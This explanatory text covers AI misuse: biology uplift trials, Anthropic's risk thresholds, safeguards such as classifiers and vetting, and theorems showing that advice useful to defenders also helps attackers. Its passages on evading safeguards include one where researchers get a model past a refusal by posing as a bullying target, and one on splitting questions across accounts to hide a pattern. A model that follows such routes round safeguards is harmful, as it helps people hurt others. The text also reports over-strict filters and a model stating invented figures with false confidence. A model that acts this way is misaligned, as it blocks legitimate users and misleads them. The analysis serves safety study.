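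## Deliberate misuse by users

Keeping people in charge of decisions is a safeguard only if those people mean well. Most of the checks described so far protect users from a system that is wrong, flattering or dishonest, but don't stop it from giving a correct answer to someone who plans to hurt others.

Honesty doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because an accurate answer about a poison is more useful to a poisoner than a hallucinated one. Nor does a lack of goals, because a predictor with no preferences about the world has no preference for the victim's survival. Bengio and colleagues exclude human misuse of an honest predictor from their safety argument, and Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access to the Scientist AI will need restriction and regulation.

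### What a malicious user can get from answers

Harmful knowledge includes facts, methods and explanations of why an attempt failed. Much of it also has legitimate uses. A doctor treating a poisoned patient, for example, needs to know how the poison works.

Help with planning turns knowledge into a sequence of steps, with supplies, costs and precautions against getting caught. Even experts can benefit. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, reports that the model's planning covered points that a scientific expert would miss.

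Some users ask for material to deceive others, such as scam messages and fake reviews. These users know the text is false, so the system's honesty with them doesn't protect the people they target. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments showed how persuasive such text can be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Mythos 5.1 reports that a variant without safeguards ran a simulated influence campaign and scored in the range the company associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls this result inconclusive because the test appears too easy for current models and didn't target real people.

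A predictor that returns only probabilities gives less help with deception, because it can't write a deceptive message. But a fraudster with ten drafts could still ask it which one a reader is most likely to believe.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than with other sources of help, such as a search engine. To measure it, researchers need a comparison group that has only those other sources.

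Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but had to work out the methods themselves.

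The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% successfully grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI access could have modestly reduced the chance of success, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

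The effect was small partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models' errors may have been an accidental safeguard in this trial, one that developers remove as they make models more accurate.

The trial doesn't rule out uplift from the models. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few participants did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate is more informative, since it makes an average uplift above about 2.6 times unlikely for these models and users.

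The trial is much weaker evidence about later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Newer systems make fewer errors in some of this work, and users may get better at getting help from them. But participants had a working laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, didn't have to obtain materials. The models also ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help, not how well safeguards would have prevented that help.

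The results look very different when novices only have to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models, also from mid-2025, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

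The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. The novices therefore missed some of the uplift available on written tasks, and uplift could grow if people used the same models better. In the laboratory, participants also needed practical skills that text conveys poorly, such as keeping cells free of contamination.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain known weapons capable of catastrophic damage and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that now limits the development of new weapons of this kind, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

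Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it admits that it is hard to be fully confident about this. It treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July 2026. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 with "some uncertainty".

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that such work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

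Other exercises showed clear weaknesses in the model. Five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Testers who assessed its chemistry found that it presented figures with the same confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them, so they had to redo the calculations to tell which figures were sound.

These findings are compatible with the laboratory trial because the tests measured different things. Hong and colleagues watched novices use mid-2025 models in a laboratory, whereas Anthropic mostly asked people with doctorates to write plans with a 2026 model. A plan that looks feasible to a grader may still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic's groups were also tiny. One chemistry trial compared seven people who had the model with three who didn't.

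A model can score well on a test and still give novices little help. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions with images, while experts averaged 0.22. But Hong and colleagues had chosen their models partly for strong results on the same test, and the novices who used those models still gained little.

Whether a model meets the CB-2 threshold also depends on how Anthropic words it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a model used to meet the threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" people seeking them, but now it must be able to replace rare human experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, so they might already have crossed the old threshold.

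The newer wording is more specific, and Anthropic added biology safeguards to the public version of Mythos 5 even though it judged that the model fell short of CB-2. Still, it gives outsiders little reassurance that a company's models stay below a threshold if the company can change that threshold as they approach it. MCNAIR, in a review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, also notes that the verdict depends heavily on evaluations that need many hours of human work. Outsiders would find these hard to repeat, especially without access to a model that has no safeguards.

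### Safeguards from training to access

Developers can try to prevent misuse by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data, which they already filter for other reasons, such as removing duplicates. A model that wasn't trained on descriptions of a method can't simply repeat them, whatever trick a user tries. But a capable model might work the method out from general science, and a model with web search might find it online. Filtering also removes knowledge that doctors and safety inspectors need. It could weaken a guardrail like the Scientist AI's, because predicting that an answer would cause harm requires information about what is dangerous.

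The next safeguard is refusal, which developers teach during post-training. The model has to judge a user's purpose from the wording of the request, which the user controls. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. They then posed as someone who expected a coworker to do this to them and wanted to prepare. The model listed likely tactics with examples, which a bully could also use.

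According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects. But it gave undesirable answers to single harmful questions somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

Classifiers are separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, so they don't depend on the model's own judgement. When one of the new classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, detects a restricted subject in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model answers instead and the user is told which one. Someone whose harmless question is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, so the developer can set the classifier more cautiously than if it led to an outright refusal.

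False alarms are still common enough to annoy people. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, suggests that about 5% of use falls back to the weaker model, though this is a commentator's rough number and not a measured rate of false refusals. If 50,000 of a million requests fell back and 100 of the million came from attackers, 99.8% of the fallbacks would affect legitimate users even if the classifiers caught every attacker.

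Missed attacks are harder to count, because an attacker who gets a useful answer has no reason to report it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. That figure doesn't measure how often safeguards miss attacks, because the participants were legitimate users working on test questions. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) for Fable 5.1, but this doesn't show how often less severe attacks succeed.

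Classifiers that judge one answer at a time can also miss cases where several harmless-looking answers add up to something the system would have refused to provide in one piece. Mattsson and colleagues point to earlier work on attackers who draw inferences from ordinary answers instead of tricking the model. Defences against such attackers make the system less useful to everyone else.

Developers can look for these patterns by reviewing an account's history, as OpenAI does when it combines warning signs from several conversations. This helps against careless users, but someone more careful can divide the questions among several accounts or companies so that no company would see the pattern. Reviewing accounts also means storing and reading private conversations, most of which are innocent.

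The last safeguard restricts who can use the most dangerous abilities. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to the public but gives Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted, including life scientists who have completed a verification programme. A vetted researcher can therefore ask questions that the public version would block.

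Vetting fails if someone obtains the model another way. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state that tried hard would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's parameters. Filters protect only the access routes on which someone has switched them on, so gaps can also open inside the company, as the contractor chats reported by The Next Web show.

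### Allowing only factual questions

Fornasiere and colleagues think two restrictions might make a public version of the Scientist AI safe enough. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode", the form used in the training data only for known information, and they couldn't ask how agents would behave. For example, they couldn't ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to make an illegal drug. A second copy of the system would estimate the harm from answering each question and filter out the dangerous ones.

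The ban on questions about agents would stop the system from supplying an expert's plan. A user would have to bring a plan and ask whether it would work, as in LawZero's earlier example of the toxin. This is an obstacle for a novice, who may not know where to begin. But having a plan checked is also valuable. If novices in the laboratory trial failed partly because they couldn't recognise wrong advice, a reliable checker would identify it for them.

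Questions about a burglar alarm show what the restrictions would and wouldn't stop:

| Question | Does the ban on agent questions stop it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| What would an expert burglar do to enter this house? | Yes | A burglar gets no plan, and neither does a security adviser |
| Does this alarm still work in a power cut? | No | The owner and the burglar both get a correct answer |
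| What would an experienced electrician check first? | Yes | A user loses harmless advice |
| Will this policy reduce carbon emissions? | Unclear | The answer depends partly on how people respond |

The question about emissions is one of LawZero's examples of what the Scientist AI should be able to answer. A strict ban on predicting people's behaviour would rule out much of economics, medicine and public policy, but users could get around a loose ban by rephrasing forbidden questions.

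The question about the power cut has to go to the harm filter. If one in 1,000 people who ask it is a burglar, blocking it would deny an answer to 999 others to stop one. Most people would probably allow the question when it concerns an alarm, but the same proportion might justify blocking a question about a weapon that could kill thousands. The filter can make this comparison, but it can't identify which of the 1,000 people is the burglar.

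A refusal can also reveal the answer. If a filter blocks questions about a dangerous procedure only when the procedure would work, a user can infer from a refusal that it would. To avoid this, designers would have to make the filter block all questions about the procedure, including those about versions that would fail.

### What the impossibility results prove

Mattsson and colleagues asked whether a clever enough adviser could prevent misuse by finding advice that helps only people with good intentions. They modeled this as a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker. Both get advice from an AI that has unlimited computing power but can't tell which of them is asking.

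An example shows how helping one side can help the other. A guard can watch either a warehouse holding £3,000 of goods or a shop holding £1,000. A thief chooses one and takes everything if the guard is elsewhere. The guard does best by watching the warehouse on three quarters of nights, chosen at random, which makes the expected loss £750 wherever the thief goes. The thief's best plan is to try the warehouse a quarter of the time, which yields an expected £750 wherever the guard is.

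Either person could work this out alone. With thousands of buildings, the hard part is finding which ones belong in the best plan. Mattsson and colleagues prove that once someone knows the defender's best plan, finding the attacker's takes little more than solving a set of linear equations. (This holds for almost all games of this kind.) It follows that an AI adviser can't meet all three of these conditions:

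- It always gives the defender enough information to work out her best plan.
- In at least one contest, it leaves the attacker without enough information to work out his.
- Everyone can read and understand its advice.

The proof assumes that the attacker can solve the linear equations and any problem the defender can solve. It matters only if finding the best plan from scratch is harder, in a technical sense, than solving those equations, because otherwise the attacker would need no advice. Computer scientists believe it is harder but haven't proved it.

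A guard who follows the public advice limits the expected loss to £750, even if the thief has read the advice too, so the theorem doesn't show that public advice leaves defenders worse off. The thief's plan is more useful against guards who never asked for advice or lack the means to follow it. The theorem also doesn't establish how much protection an adviser could provide by being slightly less helpful, and in real conflicts one side rarely loses exactly what the other gains.

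Mattsson and colleagues get more encouraging results when the AI knows a fact that the two sides don't. In one game, both sides search for a treasure in one of two places and share it if they choose the same one. Without advice, each side can expect to get half of the treasure. If the AI tells only the defender the location, her expected share rises to three quarters, but if it announces the location publicly, each side's expected share is still half.

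In another game, some facts are useful only to the defender and others only to the attacker. The AI raises the defender's expected score from one half to three quarters by announcing only the facts useful to her. Announcing everything would leave it at one half. A health service does something similar when it publishes the symptoms and treatment of a poisoning but not the recipe for the poison. This works only where the two kinds of facts can be separated, which isn't possible with the burglar's question about the alarm.

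An adviser can also do harm by staying silent. In a third example, the AI's goal is to help a defender who may be strong or weak, and it announces when she is strong because this deters attacks. Attackers then take its silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack. The defender's average score falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it.

Developers can choose which of the theorem's conditions to relax. They can make advice less exact for everyone, but paying customers will dislike this and competitors may not follow. They can also treat users differently by vetting them or asking follow-up questions that a real defender could answer more easily than an attacker. Mattsson and colleagues warn that an attacker can invent experiences or behave well for a while, and will do so if the advice is worth the effort.

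### Who gets access

Vetting users requires somebody to decide who may use a powerful oracle, and excluding people can do serious harm. In Anthropic's crop exercise, people used Mythos 5 to design a defence in 16 hours. A laboratory outside the trusted programme would not have that advantage, while attackers with stolen access could still use the model.

Developers currently make most of these decisions, and their safety concerns can coincide with their commercial interests. Anthropic also put classifiers on Fable 5 that block some help with building advanced AI models. It says that speeding up other developers could be dangerous if they lack adequate safeguards. This is a serious argument, but the restriction also slows Anthropic's competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive influenced the decision.

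Governments can overrule a developer. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, states that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. Anthropic released their successors in September. A government could use the same power to keep a dangerous system from hostile states or to reserve a useful one for itself.

Restricting access also concentrates power among those who keep it. A government could use an honest predictor to find out which policy would save the most lives or, just as accurately, which of its critics would be easiest to silence. The guardrail might withhold the second answer from an ordinary user, but it does not protect against an operator who can change its threshold or switch it off, unless someone outside the organisation can see what the operator asks and has the authority to intervene.
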